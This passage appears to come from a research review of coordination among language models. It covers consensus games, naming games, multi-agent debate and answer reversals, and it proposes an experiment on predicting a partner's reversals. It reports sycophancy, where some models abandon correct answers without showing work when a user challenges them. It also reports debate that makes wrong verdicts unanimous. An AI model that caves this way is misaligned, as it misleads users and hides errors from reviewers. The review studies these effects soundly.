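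The prompts supplied something close to a shared witness, and most models failed to use it. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded. Because the right word changed with what the partner knew, its success is better evidence of reasoning about a partner's knowledge than a match on a favourite city. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage, and every model was paired with a copy of itself. The prompts also covered only the first few levels of the hierarchy.

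### Agreeing by exchanging messages

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to settle on a number. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents saw each other's proposals and reasons, then voted on whether they had agreed. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A group succeeded if all its honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

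Even with no saboteurs, the agents succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of 600 games. The success rate was 67.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 15.8 per cent for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Deleting a warning that some agents might be malicious raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 59.1 to 75.4 per cent. The agents could all have agreed after one exchange by adopting the lowest starting number, but they had no such rule and had to find one by talking.

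Most failures were timeouts. In games with saboteurs, groups rarely stopped without a valid agreement, so the agents mainly had trouble reaching agreement rather than recognising it. Any success came from communication, since the starting numbers were random and every agent could see the proposals. These are small, older models, and current ones may do better. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports similar failures in groups with few enough saboteurs for a classical algorithm to guarantee agreement.

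Even when agents interact, it can be hard to tell whether their agreement comes from communication or training. In naming games, pairs of agents try to choose the same name, and a whole population can end up using one. Critics suspect that language models do this by recalling published research on such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that when a model was shown the prompt, it described a repeated two-player game and recommended keeping the first name that worked. That strategy is poor in a large population, which is the case most of the research covers, so the model was probably not relying on that research.

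Some theorists assume that communication produces common knowledge. *DICE* (2026), a mathematical model of coordination between language models, treats everything in a shared transcript as common knowledge. This assumption is reasonable for the words themselves if every agent is sure to read them, but not for the conclusions the agents draw from them.

### Whether debate leads to the truth

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that most of the benefit comes from having several answers to start with. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9 per cent on seven tests when they voted without debating, while the best form of debate averaged 73.8 per cent.

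They model each agent's belief as an urn of balls. Suppose an agent has six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so that it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. Each answer it hears adds a ball for that answer. If the other agents have the same mix of balls, the expected share of balls for the right answer after one more answer is (6 + 0.6)/11, which is still 0.6. The agents change each other's beliefs, but on average they don't become more likely to be right.

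This result assumes that agents give every answer equal weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that beliefs do drift towards the truth if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often correct. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory by Hu and colleagues in which one strong correct response makes the next round more likely to be right.

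Some experiments suggest that debate helps. In *Physics of Agents* (2026), groups tended to move towards the right answer on factual questions, and every model switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. But models also improve when they have more time to think, and the paper suggests that the groups benefited in a similar way.

To separate the two effects, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debates with a control in which the same agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. The study tested three small open models, with three copies of the same model in each debate. Debate raised accuracy over an initial majority vote by about one percentage point for two of the models and by less for the third. It made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than in the control.

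Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, studied seven models from different providers as they judged whether programs were correct. On the 291 programs with usable answers in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent after one round of debate, while accuracy changed by less than one point. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous, so no one could detect a mistake by looking for disagreement.

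Communication explains only part of this convergence. Asking the judges to look again without showing them the others' verdicts produced 79.6 per cent of the rise in unanimity, and showing them those verdicts without the reasons produced 91.5 per cent. The judges may have converged on a second look because they shared habits, or because they all had the same program as evidence. Random verdicts also swayed them, and shared evidence cannot explain that effect.

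Debating agents can still tell that they agree more easily than models that answer separately, because they can read each other's answers. But they give their final answers after the last exchange, so each agent has seen only what the others said one round earlier. Among Shu's judges, this hardly mattered by the third round, when only 2 of 2,037 verdicts changed. An agent that knew this could be almost certain of the others' final verdicts, though it would have much less reason to think them correct.

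### How often models reverse an answer

Shu's judges changed 11.8 per cent of their verdicts in the first round of debate, 0.7 per cent in the second and 0.1 per cent in the third. Many reversals would happen even without a debate. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed. Of their 5,200 answers, 3,277 (63 per cent) were stable when each copy reconsidered alone.

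Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 frontier models in about 760,000 replayed conversations, comparing the same conversation with and without a challenge from the user. They found that a single reversal rate is misleading because it counts correcting a mistake the same as giving in to the user. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. The models that gave in most when a user asserted the opposite answer were not generally those that gave in most when a user only expressed doubt.

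Reversals also happen before a model gives its final answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupted models as they reasoned and made them answer immediately. Their answers changed and soon changed back about three times in each piece of reasoning. Anyone counting a model's switches must therefore decide which answers to treat as verdicts.

None of these figures is a switching tolerance. A user who says "I doubt it" gives no evidence about the question, and a model that reverses its answer in response is not following a decision method in Namachivayam's sense. Measuring switching tolerance would require counting how many times a model reverses its verdict on one hypothesis while true evidence accumulates, and no study here reports that count.

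### Predicting another model's reversals

An outside observer can predict some reversals. According to *Who Flips?* (2026), models were more likely to give up an answer under challenge if they had first expressed it with more uncertainty or at greater length. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) fitted a statistical observer to some of a model's responses and used it to predict the model's other responses. This worked better for more capable models. But neither paper had one model predict another's behavior.

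The closest evidence comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour. Other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did, with scores of 0.35 and 0.24. Self-descriptions therefore seem to reflect how AI systems behave in general rather than anything specific to the model giving them. That may be enough to predict how a typical partner will behave, but not when a particular one will change its conclusion.

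There appears to be no study of whether one model can predict another's reversals. A related proposal in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would credit a group with approximate common knowledge if the agents' beliefs about a fact and about each other's beliefs match, if they acknowledge each other's knowledge, and if nobody revises a belief about the fact for at least three turns. The last condition is too weak for inductive learners, because a learner that has affirmed "exactly two 1s" may see a hundred more digits before a third 1 appears and it has to withdraw the claim.

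A better experiment would have two models from different developers read the same sequence of digits, one at a time, and judge whether it contains "none or exactly two 1s". A perfect method needs up to three switches after its first Yes, so the researchers could compare each model's reversals with a known standard. After every digit, each model would give its verdict, predict the other's next verdict, and say what it thinks the other predicts about it. The scoring should focus on the moments when a verdict changes, because if a partner reverses twice in a hundred digits, a model that always predicts no change is right 98 per cent of the time but misses both reversals.

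The researchers should also compare each prediction with the model's own next verdict, to check whether the model simply predicts that its partner will do the same. They could then tell some pairs that both models are reading the same digits, and have other pairs read the same digits without being told. Further pairs could receive a written plan or be allowed to exchange messages. If the models predicted each other's reversals equally well whether or not they had been told that the digits were shared, they would be relying on common habits rather than using the sequence as a shared witness.
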